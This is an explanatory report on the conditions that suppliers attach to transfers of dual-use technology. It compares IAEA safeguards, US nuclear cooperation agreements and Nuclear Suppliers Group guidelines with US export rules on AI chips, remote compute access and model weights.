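# Safety conditions attached to technology transfer, from nuclear and biosafety cooperation to frontier AI

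## What is a safety condition on a technology transfer?

A safety condition on a technology transfer is a duty or limit that the recipient must accept to get or keep the technology. It is meant to prevent accidents, misuse or transfer to others. Governments attach such conditions to dual-use technologies, which have civilian uses but also military or other harmful ones. For example, a country that wants a nuclear reactor from abroad accepts inspectors, and a company that wants a powerful computer chip promises that no army will use it. Conditions give the supplier state, where the technology comes from, an option between refusing the deal and selling without restrictions.

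The oldest large system of this kind is nuclear. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that it is not used for weapons, entered into force in 1957. A treaty on genetically modified organisms, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, followed in 2000. The United States attached conditions to supercomputer exports in the late twentieth century and now does the same for chips used for artificial intelligence.

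A rule of January 2026 shows the step from refusal to condition. Until then, American officials presumed that they would deny any licence to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they decide case by case, provided the exporter certifies a list of facts about the chips, the buyer and the use. (The Bureau is the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports.)

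Two of the clauses on that list are not safety conditions, because they protect a lead over a rival and would do so even if nobody could misuse the chips. The exporter must show that American customers will face no delay, and the computing performance shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received in the same product. The Bureau justifies both on grounds of national security, and they may well serve it.

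### What counts as a transfer

A recipient can get a technology as physical goods, materials, know-how, or a service that someone else runs for it remotely. Materials such as uranium fuel get used up, so the recipient has to buy them again.

US export rules cover know-how as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of those rules, defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the country, but also as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, reading a plan or hearing an explanation is enough. A visiting foreign engineer can therefore receive a deemed export by reading a colleague's screen.

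The same chapter also covers later transfers. Moving an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export. A change of user or use within one country is an in-country transfer, even if the item does not move. Handing over a password also requires a licence if the person doing so knows it will release controlled technology to someone without a licence. Published information and software generally fall outside the rules.

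Remote service fits this scheme badly, because a firm that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in a third country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close that route. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The rule still works by licensing chip exports. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, in another country under a US arms embargo or in Macau.

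### Three aims under one word

"Safety" in ordinary speech covers at least three aims, and a condition that serves one of them may do nothing for the others.

The IAEA's glossary (2022) distinguishes nuclear safety from nuclear security. Safety means proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. Security means preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, such as theft and sabotage. The IAEA acknowledges that the distinction is not exact: security deals with people who mean harm, while safety covers harm from radiation whatever its cause. Some arrangements, such as controlling access to a site, concern both and can help one while hindering the other, as when a locked door that stops a thief also slows an evacuation.

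Non-proliferation, the aim of keeping a technology out of weapons programmes, lies outside both the safety standards and the security guidance in that glossary. The IAEA pursues it through safeguards, the accounting and inspections its staff use to verify that countries keep their non-proliferation obligations. The US nuclear regulator's glossary entry *Safeguards* gives the word two meanings. Inside the United States it covers a plant's own accounting for nuclear material, together with its guards and physical protection, while at the IAEA it means verifying promises of peaceful use.

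The conditions a transfer needs depend on who would cause the harm. Take a research reactor whose fresh fuel contains five kilograms of uranium-235 at an enrichment of 20% or more, which puts it in the IAEA's top category for physical protection. A pump could fail by accident, an employee could steal from the state by selling some of the fuel, or the government itself could use the fuel for a bomb. The state can enforce safety and security rules against the first two, perhaps with outside advice, but its own police and regulator can't be relied on to stop the government. A foreign or international inspector is therefore needed before others have reason to believe the state's promise not to build weapons.

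For AI, an accident would be damage that nobody intended a system to do, a security failure might be a stolen model or a smuggled chip, and the counterpart of non-proliferation is keeping the technology away from armies and weapons programmes. The nine certifications in the January 2026 rule deal with security and non-proliferation. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. No certification concerns accidents or the behaviour of models that the buyer trains. The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test whether the chips perform as the exporter has stated, but this has little to do with safety in the IAEA's sense.

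### Where a condition attaches, and for how long

Some safety conditions apply to the item transferred, such as a ceiling on a chip's speed or a promise not to use one particular reactor for explosives. Others apply to the facility, such as a requirement for guards at a data centre or a right for inspectors to enter a reactor building. The broadest apply to the whole state. Comprehensive safeguards are the standard example, since they apply to all nuclear material in a country and not only to what a supplier delivered. Another example is a duty to set up a regulator before the equipment arrives.

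The choice matters because a government can easily get round narrow conditions without breaking them. A government with one inspected reactor and one uninspected reactor can honour every promise about the first and make plutonium in the second. Conditions on the whole state close that gap, but they also require recipients to open sites to which the supplier contributed nothing, which they have an obvious reason to resent.

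Listing a country in an export rule does not mean that its government has accepted any conditions. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, which means moving an item to a user or use that the conditions forbid. Whoever ships or transfers the chips must get the licence.

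Conditions also differ in how long they last. Some end when the item is exported. Under the January rule, the laboratory checks every shipment before it leaves, and may do this by testing a sample. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale. Other conditions last as long as the item works. For example, a data-centre operator that rents out the licensed chips needs the agreement of the Bureau of Industry and Security to pass model weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence application.

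A supplier can withhold the goods before delivery. After delivery, its influence depends on what the recipient still needs from it, such as fuel, spare parts or the next shipment, and compliance is harder to check. American officials may carry out verifications abroad after a shipment, but the Bureau of Industry and Security commits them to act with due care in the host's jurisdiction and to follow the host's laws as far as possible.

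### Compute, model weights and hosted access

Three AI terms need explaining before chips and models can stand beside reactors and seeds.

*Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and by extension the chips that supply it. American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. The January 2026 rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000. The November rule on remote service has a threshold of 12 million combined TPP, which would take more than 570 of the chips that the January rule covers.

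*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training means running large amounts of data through the model and adjusting these numbers until the output improves. It can occupy thousands of chips for months, but the result is a file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run and alter the model.

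*Hosted access* leaves the model file with the provider. The user sends a request over a network, the provider's machines compute the answer, and the provider can refuse the request or close the account. A customer who rents compute instead runs its own model on someone else's chips, and may leave with a new set of weights.

Much writing on AI governance treats chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and found that several proposals borrow the logic of controlling a scarce physical input. The approach is attractive because chips are physical objects, while AI is otherwise digital and hard to detect. Critics she cites reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy, so limits on chips also affect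 hospitals and banks. Hatz still defends the comparison because she thinks that even learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

### Five questions for any regime

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five international security agreements by their purpose, their powers, their governance and a case of non-compliance. With a transfer it also matters what changes hands and whether the supplier can take it back. That suggests five questions:

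1. Who writes the condition?
2. What does the recipient get?
3. Who checks what?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Can the supplier withdraw access after delivery?

The cases that Wasil and colleagues describe show why the middle three belong there. Agreements often offer a benefit to attract members, as the IAEA does with help for peaceful nuclear energy. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed it. The IAEA has inspectors to detect violations, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. The IAEA's Board of Governors can refer a state to the Council.

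Here are short answers for four typical transfers.

| | Research reactor | Modified seed | AI chip | File of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the condition? | Supplier state and IAEA | Importing state, under the Cartagena Protocol | Supplier state, in an export licence | Mostly the developer, in a contract or licence |
| What does the recipient get? | A machine, fuel and training | A living, reproducing plant variety | Years of computing power | The complete model |
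| Who checks what? | IAEA inspectors check fuel and its use | Importing state reviews the risks before first release | A laboratory tests speed before export; officials may visit later | Usually nobody, once the file is on the recipient's machines |
| What follows a breach? | Referral to the Security Council; supplier may stop deliveries | Penalties under the importing state's own law | Penalties; loss of future licences | A lawsuit, or no access to the next version |
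| Can the supplier withdraw access? | In part, through fuel and spare parts | Hardly, once the seed is in the ground | In part, through software, service and replacements | No |

The entries for seeds and weights in the first row are odd. For seeds, the recipient state sets the conditions, whereas in nuclear transfers the supplier state does. For weights, the state has largely stopped setting conditions. The United States created an export class for them in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the class, and removed the class in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The January 2026 rule limits passing on weights, but the limit binds the buyer only because it wanted the chips.

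The four differ most, however, in how easily they can be copied or withdrawn. Reproducing a research reactor takes years and an industrial base, although engineers who have run one keep what they learned. The owner of an advanced chip cannot copy it, because only a few factories in the world can make one. A diverted chip also leaves an empty slot that an inspector might notice. Seeds multiply on their own each season, and for some crops pollen can carry the new genes into a neighbour's field. Model weights can be copied quickly and at almost no cost, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place.

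The supplier's ability to withdraw a technology follows a similar order. A reactor needs fresh fuel, which the supplier can withhold, though it can't take back fuel already on site. A chip needs no refuelling and may keep working for years after a dispute, unless it depends on software keys that expire. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the same authorisation for a key that renews the use of hardware as for the hardware itself, and a licence requirement that arises after the sale applies to the next key. A supplier has no similar way to withdraw seed already in a field or model weights on someone else's drive. But a developer that keeps the weights and sells only hosted access can end the service within minutes, so for an AI model the answer to the fifth question depends almost entirely on how the supplier chose to deliver it.

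## What does a state accept when it takes nuclear help from the IAEA?

A government that takes nuclear help from the IAEA always promises to use it only for peaceful purposes. It must also follow the IAEA's safety standards and its recommendations on guarding nuclear material, where these are relevant. The IAEA makes inspections a condition of its help for only a few kinds of project, although most recipients have already accepted inspections under a separate treaty.

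These duties come from the IAEA's Statute, the agreement each recipient signs, a 1979 set of principles, and a 1977 annex on when safeguards apply.

### The Statute

Article II of the IAEA's Statute commits the organisation to spreading the benefits of atomic energy and to ensuring, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose. The qualifier means the IAEA must try to prevent this but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

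Under Article III of its Statute, the IAEA may apply safeguards to whatever it provides, including materials, equipment, services and information. It may also apply them to an arrangement between states if those states ask, or to any of a single state's nuclear activities if that state asks. Its safety standards likewise apply to operations that use IAEA help, and to other operations only on request.

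The same article forbids the IAEA to attach "political, economic, military, or other conditions incompatible with" the Statute. The IAEA can still set conditions, since the Statute itself contains several, but it cannot add demands such as requiring the recipient to buy its reactors from a particular country or support an ally at the United Nations.

Under Article XI of the IAEA Statute, a state can ask for the agency's help in getting materials, equipment or services for a project. The 35-member Board of Governors decides on each request. It must consider whether the project is useful, whether the state has the plans, money and staff to carry it out, whether its health and safety standards are adequate, and whether it could get what it needs without help. If the Board approves, the state signs a project agreement in which it promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts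 safeguards on the project.

Article XII lists what the IAEA may then do, as far as each power is relevant to the project:

- examine the design of a reactor or other specialised facility, and approve or reject it on grounds of military use, safety and ease of inspection
- require health and safety measures
- demand operating records and progress reports
- approve the method by which the state reprocesses spent fuel, and require it to deposit surplus plutonium with the IAEA
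- send inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" they need, and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items.

These are strong powers on paper, and future recipients, India above all, resisted them when governments negotiated the Statute.

An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the breach at once and informs all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. A state that does not do so within a reasonable time can lose its assistance. The Board can also call for the return of materials and equipment, but the IAEA has no force of its own to recover them if the state refuses. For persistent violations, the General Conference of all members can suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

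Under Article XVIII, a state that withdraws from the IAEA keeps the obligations it took on in its project agreements under Article XI.

### The agreement and the 1979 principles

Most IAEA help today consists of experts, training and equipment, not reactors or fuel, and comes through the agency's technical cooperation programme. *The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (IAEA, 1979; INFCIRC/267) still sets the programme's rules. In June 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, told the Board that the document's criteria for screening projects were sufficient and effective.

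Before receiving help, a government must sign an agreement with the IAEA. In the standard text, the Revised Supplementary Agreement, the government promises to use the help only for peaceful purposes. This rules out nuclear weapons, any other military purpose and anything that could contribute to proliferation, including research on an explosive device. The ban on military purposes also covers reactors for naval submarines.

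The principles apply whoever pays. A donor state cannot avoid them by funding a project itself and using the IAEA only as an intermediary.

The recipient must also apply the IAEA's safety standards "where relevant" to operations that use the help. To the extent relevant, it must apply the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, such as guards, fences and locks, to nuclear facilities, equipment and materials directly connected with the programme. The IAEA's principles include no procedure for deciding what is relevant in either case, which leaves much of that decision to the officials who design each project. The G-77 and China reject nuclear security as a precondition for projects.

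The principles also bind the IAEA, which must respect the recipient's sovereignty, give help only to or through governments, and let the requesting government define what it needs. They repeat almost word for word the Statute's ban on conditions incompatible with its provisions.

### The two-part test for safeguards

The annex to the principles contains rules that the Board adopted in September 1977 to decide which technical assistance requires safeguards. Few requests involved anything close to weapons technology, and the help was mostly equipment and expert visits rather than nuclear material. Under the rules, safeguards apply only to projects that meet two conditions.

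The project must first fall into one of four sensitive areas:

1. uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235
2. reprocessing of spent fuel, which separates out the plutonium
3. production of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium
4. handling of plutonium, including the manufacture of fuel that contains it.

The IAEA's help must also make a "substantial contribution" to the project. The annex sets no numerical threshold. Officials weigh the nature and scope of the information, the significance of the equipment, and the nature and size of the project.

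Earlier rules relied more on numbers. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) applied safeguards to nuclear facilities that the IAEA had supplied or "substantially assisted", but exempted reactors with a heat output below 3 megawatts, up to a total of 6 megawatts per state. If safeguarded fuel let a reactor that was not itself under safeguards run at more than twice the power it could otherwise reach, all the plutonium the reactor made came under safeguards.

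The Board dropped such thresholds in 1977 because it found that precise and meaningful ones were hard to draw up. Officials who judge case by case can consider things that a formula would miss, but the result then depends on how carefully they read each proposal. American auditors have since questioned the screening. If a state disagrees with the officials, the Board decides.

The four areas do not include reactors, even though any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes some plutonium. A state can therefore get expert advice on running a research reactor without triggering the test. Article XI covers part of this gap by applying safeguards to any reactor that the IAEA supplies under a project agreement.

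Even in the sensitive areas, a state never has to accept safeguards to use information that is freely available to the public, such as journals or unclassified reports, or to take part in IAEA conferences, symposia, training courses or general exchanges of nuclear data. Fellowships and scientific visits are normally exempt too, but if they add up to a substantial contribution, officials must bring the matter to the Board.

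These exemptions are practical, since no inspector could track how a journal article is used. But they leave a weakness, because trained engineers keep their know-how.

Under the annex, a state also needs no new safeguards agreement if it already has a suitable one covering the activity. Most states do, because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept comprehensive safeguards. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024. The test is therefore much less important in practice, because a project in a sensitive area adds no new inspection duty for nearly all recipients.

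The test matters most for states such as India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty and have safeguards only on particular facilities and materials. If such a state wants substantial help in a sensitive area that its safeguards agreements do not cover, it must conclude a new agreement before the help is delivered. The new agreement covers the materials and facilities that use the transferred technology, and it takes effect only if the help is given.

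### Two projects

Suppose a country wants rice that tolerates salty soil. Its agriculture ministry asks the IAEA for a gamma irradiator, a visiting plant breeder and a fellowship for a young scientist. The irradiator exposes seeds to radiation from cobalt-60, which causes random mutations. Breeders then grow the seeds and keep the few plants that tolerate salt better.

IAEA officials must review the ministry's request for a cobalt-60 irradiator, as they do every request for equipment and expert services. Crop breeding is in none of the four areas, so the test ends at its first part, regardless of the project's size. The ministry must still use the irradiator peacefully. It must also meet the safety standards, because an unshielded source of that strength can kill its operator. The physical-protection recommendations cited in the 1979 principles hardly apply, because they concern nuclear material,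 and cobalt-60 is not nuclear material in the Statute's sense. The IAEA has separate guidance on guarding radioactive sources.

Suppose a research institute in another country wants to make fuel from a mixture of uranium and plutonium. Its government asks for glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling plutonium, and for a specialist to help set them up. The request clearly falls into the fourth area.

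Whether the contribution is substantial depends on what the institute already has. The glove boxes would almost certainly count if the institute had no others. A replacement radiation monitor for a laboratory that already works with plutonium probably would not. Careful officials could disagree about cases in between.

If officials judge the help substantial, the Director General must tell the Board so when he submits the draft programme. A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement does not have to sign another, because the existing one already obliges it to report the laboratory and its plutonium, but a country without suitable safeguards must sign an agreement before the glove boxes arrive. The Director General can approve minor changes to an ordinary project without going to the Board, but any change to a project that requires safeguards must go back to it.

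Safeguards would not apply if the institute only sent two people to an IAEA training course, but they might if it sent people on a series of long fellowships in plutonium chemistry.

### How inspectors check

The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the IAEA's 1965 rules for safeguards on supplied items, which were extended in 1966 and 1968. Under these rules, the state would first send the IAEA the plutonium laboratory's design. It would then keep records of all the nuclear material and of how the laboratory operates, and send regular reports based on them. Inspectors would audit the records and measure the material. Comprehensive safeguards follow the same basic sequence.

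Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, call accounting for material a fundamental safeguards measure. The calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the laboratory starts the year with 12 kilograms of plutonium, receives 3 and ships 2, it should have 13 left. If inspectors measure 12.9, then 0.1 kilograms is unaccounted for. The difference does not necessarily mean theft, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

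The IAEA uses the *significant quantity* to judge how much a gap matters. This is the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

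The last figure is higher because a state would have to enrich the uranium further before making a bomb. The five kilograms of uranium-235 in the research reactor fuel described earlier are a fifth of a significant quantity.

Inspectors also have to find a loss soon enough for others to react. They aim to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

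Accounting can meet these goals fairly comfortably in a small laboratory, but meeting them is harder in a large plant. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%, the uncertainty is 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities. Someone who stole small amounts over time could stay within that margin and go undetected by the accounting.

Seals and cameras help close the gap. After counting the contents of a store, an inspector can seal its door, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, there is less need to recount. Cameras record whether anyone moves a container between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, collected nearly 1,000 samples and carried out nearly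 3,000 field verifications, in a system that covers 191 states.

In practice, inspectors have less freedom than Article XII suggests. Under the rules in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, they must keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum that works. They may not run a facility or give orders to its staff, and they must protect commercial secrets. Only the Board can ask a state to stop building or operating a plant. The IAEA's review of designs also became narrower. Article XII allows it to reject a design on military or safety grounds, but under these rules it only checks that safeguards will work at the facility.

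The same rules exempt small amounts at a state's request, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, so two kilograms at 50% use up the whole allowance. Below 20%, uranium counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment, so the allowance covers 20 kilograms at 10% (20 × 5 × 0.1² = 1).

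Safeguards on supplied material can last for decades. They end if the material goes back to its supplier under certain conditions, if the IAEA finds that it has been consumed or is beyond recovery, or if the safeguards agreement expires. Plutonium made from safeguarded fuel is also safeguarded. The state may not send the material abroad until the IAEA is satisfied with the arrangements there, which usually means safeguards in the receiving country.

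These checks start from what a state declares, so they can miss a secret laboratory. After inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and access to more places to look for undeclared activities. States sign it separately, and they do not have to sign it to receive technical cooperation.

### Who pays for the help and the inspections

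The IAEA funds nuclear assistance separately from safeguards, its checks on how nuclear technology is used. Under Article XIV of the Statute, member states share the cost of safeguards through their compulsory dues. Charges to recipients and voluntary contributions must cover the assistance.

The main source of money for IAEA nuclear help is the Technical Cooperation Fund. Each year the IAEA sets a target for the fund and suggests a share for each member. The target for 2024 was €96 million. According to IAEA figures, 111 of the 177 members paid their full share that year, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. The fund still reached 95% of its target, so the members that paid nothing must mostly have had small shares.

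The programme reached 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed. The full funding target, divided evenly, would have given each about €640,000, and projects are correspondingly modest. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, counted 232 active national projects in Asia and the Pacific at the end of 2025, with 39 states and territories taking part, or about six each (*Agenda item 3*, 2026).

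The IAEA's technical cooperation report for 2025 went to the Board in June 2026. Payments to the technical cooperation fund had risen to 99.6% of the target, according to the G-77 and China, but total new resources for the programme had fallen, as had new extrabudgetary money, which donors give on top of the fund. The target for 2026 is €98 million, only about 2% above the 2024 figure. The IAEA has advised governments planning national projects for 2028 and 2029 to base their budgets on what they received in the previous cycle.

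Health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security received the largest shares of spending in 2025, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026). The rice project is therefore much more typical than the plutonium laboratory. Some of the money also helps recipients meet the safety standards attached to the rest of the aid.

The G-77 and China complain that the programme has not grown with the number of countries it serves, and that the fund compares badly with the money for the IAEA's other work. They want funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". Compulsory dues do not guarantee this either, because members can pay late. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement on the IAEA's finances, records that the Director General warned the Board in June 2026 that the IAEA could cover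 its operations only until mid-August.

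## What do nuclear supplier states demand in addition?

Supplier states ask for more than the IAEA does, above all for a say in what happens to nuclear material after delivery. A country that buys an American reactor needs US consent before it reprocesses the spent fuel or passes it to a third country. Suppliers may also add political and commercial demands, because the IAEA Statute's limits on such conditions apply only to the IAEA.

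Most suppliers follow a shared set of guidelines, but the terms differ widely between buyers. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing. India gained access to the world market while keeping its nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026 that leaves open the possibility of enrichment and will probably take effect in December.

### Nine criteria in American law

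The United States sets its minimum terms in Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, so diplomats call the resulting deals "123 agreements". The section forbids major nuclear cooperation with another country until an agreement contains certain promises. American companies need a 123 agreement before they can export reactors and fuel, though it doesn't oblige anyone to buy or sell anything.

The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter controls, lists nine criteria. In plain terms they are:

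1. Safeguards stay on the supplied material and equipment permanently.
2. A recipient that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state accepts comprehensive IAEA safeguards.
3. The recipient uses nothing it receives for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand its supplies back if the recipient explodes a nuclear device, or ends or breaks its safeguards agreement.
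5. The recipient passes nothing on without American consent.
6. It protects the material adequately against theft and sabotage.
7. It does not enrich or reprocess the material without American consent.
8. It needs American approval for the way it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions apply to whatever the recipient makes or builds with sensitive American technology.

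The first criterion still applies after the agreement ends. If a country buys a reactor under a 30-year agreement and later lets the agreement lapse, the reactor, its fuel and the plutonium in the spent fuel stay under safeguards for as long as the country has them.

The right of consent in the seventh criterion comes with supplied equipment as well as supplied material. If the same country loads its American reactor with uranium from Kazakhstan, it still needs American consent to reprocess the spent fuel, because an American reactor made the plutonium. The United States can give this consent years ahead, as it did for Japan, which may reprocess spent fuel for its civilian power programme without asking each time.

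But the nine criteria do not stop a country from enriching its own uranium in a plant it built with its own technology. To prevent that, the United States must obtain a separate promise, and most of the argument over the Emirati and Saudi agreements is about whether to insist on one.

Suppliers' right to demand items back is probably weaker than it looks. A country can return fresh fuel, but a reactor that has run for years is large, radioactive and hard to return, and a government that has just tested a bomb seems unlikely to return anything.

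The president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine criteria if insisting on that criterion would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defence. Both houses of Congress must then approve the agreement. An agreement that meets all nine takes effect unless Congress votes against it within 90 days of continuous session, a count that leaves out long recesses. The president can veto such a vote, so opponents in effect need two-thirds of each house.

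Successive American administrations asked for more than this legal minimum, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy. Their extra demands included the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared activities, and a promise never to enrich or reprocess. American officials call that promise the "gold standard", and members of Congress often use the term to include the protocol as well.

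The United States has insisted on the Additional Protocol far more consistently than on the "gold standard", a promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 U.S. nuclear cooperation agreements in force, of which only those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan meet the gold standard. Only two partners, Argentina and Brazil, lack an Additional Protocol, and they have their own regional inspection arrangement.

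### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Strict American terms achieve little if the buyer can get the same reactor elsewhere on easier terms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 governments, exists to prevent that. According to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*, the group was formed in response to India's first nuclear test, in which India misused American and Canadian supplies. The group adopted its first guidelines in 1978.

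The guidelines centre on a list of items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and reprocessing equipment. Members call it the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. In 1992 the group added a second list, which covers dual-use goods such as certain machine tools and high-strength alloys.

Until 1992 the guidelines required safeguards only on the exported item and what came from it. That year, after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, the members made comprehensive safeguards a condition of new supply to states without recognised nuclear-weapon status. This condition is broader than the IAEA's own rule for technical assistance, which lets a state outside the NPT accept inspections of only one project.

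The group tightened its terms for enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, after seven years of debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a research institute, traces the change to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the spread of Pakistan's nuclear technology. A recipient must now belong to the NPT, comply with its safeguards obligations, and have its own export controls and an Additional Protocol in force. Until it has the protocol in force, it may apply "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". These can include a regional arrangement, and the IAEA's Board must have approved them.

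That alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, and it reflects a compromise. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011) explains that some members wanted above all to stop the know-how from spreading, while others feared discrimination by the few countries that already did nearly all the world's commercial fuel processing. Developing countries outside the group have long made a similar complaint.

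The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a change to the guidelines or the admission of a new member, but no common body can stop a member's export. Each government applies the guidelines through its own licensing law. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes how Russia and then China tested the group's credibility after the Cold War. Russia exported nuclear equipment to India, and China exported it to Pakistan, although neither buyer had comprehensive safeguards. The group had no way to penalize either supplier.

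Even so, Carnegie's researchers found that the guidelines inform decisions in Israel, India and Pakistan, none of which belongs to the group.

### The Emirates, India and Saudi Arabia

The three buyers got very different terms under this one system.

| | United Arab Emirates | India | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agreement | 2009 | 2008 | Signed July 2026 |
| Member of the NPT? | Yes | No | Yes |
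| IAEA safeguards | All nuclear material | Civilian facilities that India lists | All nuclear material |
| Additional Protocol | Yes | Yes, a weaker version | No |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Renounced | India already does both | Enrichment possible after a joint study |
| Approval in Congress | Ordinary review | Exemption, with a vote in favour | Ordinary review |

The United Arab Emirates had no enrichment industry when its government announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium. A 2009 agreement with the United States made that promise binding, and the Emirates then ordered four power reactors from South Korea. Most states, Menton notes, have concluded that buying enriched uranium on the world market costs less than making it.

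If the United States gives another state in the region more favourable terms, the United Arab Emirates can ask to revise its own agreement.

India had tested weapons in 1974 and 1998 and refused to join the NPT, so it could not meet the second criterion. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act to allow an exemption. India divided its nuclear facilities into civilian and military ones, and agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, some still under construction, under IAEA safeguards. The other eight, and all its weapons facilities, stayed closed to inspectors. India also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

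American law restricted nuclear sales to India, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 guidelines also kept Russian, French and other suppliers from selling freely to the country. In September 2008 the group, which governments had founded in response to India's first nuclear test, agreed by consensus to exempt India from its demand for comprehensive safeguards, its largest exception.

The 2011 criteria limit enrichment and reprocessing technology to members of the NPT. India, which has not joined the treaty, can still import reactors and fuel, but Indian newspapers and opposition parties attacked the criteria as a reversal of the waiver. A Reuters report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Suppliers Tighten Trade Rules* (2011) had predicted that the decision would irritate India, since Washington had helped India win the waiver three years before.

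Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States over nuclear cooperation for more than a decade, and the talks stalled repeatedly because it would not sign an Additional Protocol or renounce enrichment and reprocessing. It has belonged to the NPT since 1988 and has had comprehensive safeguards since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. But until 2024, a protocol for states with hardly any nuclear material suspended most of the checks.

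The Trump administration dropped both demands. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was one of the two cabinet secretaries who recommended the agreement to the president. As a senator, he had co-written a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to meet both demands.

### What the Saudi agreement allows

The agreement sets out a procedure that could lead the United States to supply enrichment technology, but does not oblige it to do so. The two governments first carry out a two-year study of whether enrichment in either country makes commercial sense. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia may host enrichment up to 5% uranium-235, the usual level for power reactors. A second study could lead to enrichment up to 20%.

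The step from 5% to 20% matters because most of the enrichment work comes early. By the standard formula, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, reaching 5% takes about 70% of the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium at 90%, and reaching 20% takes about 90% of that work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67%.

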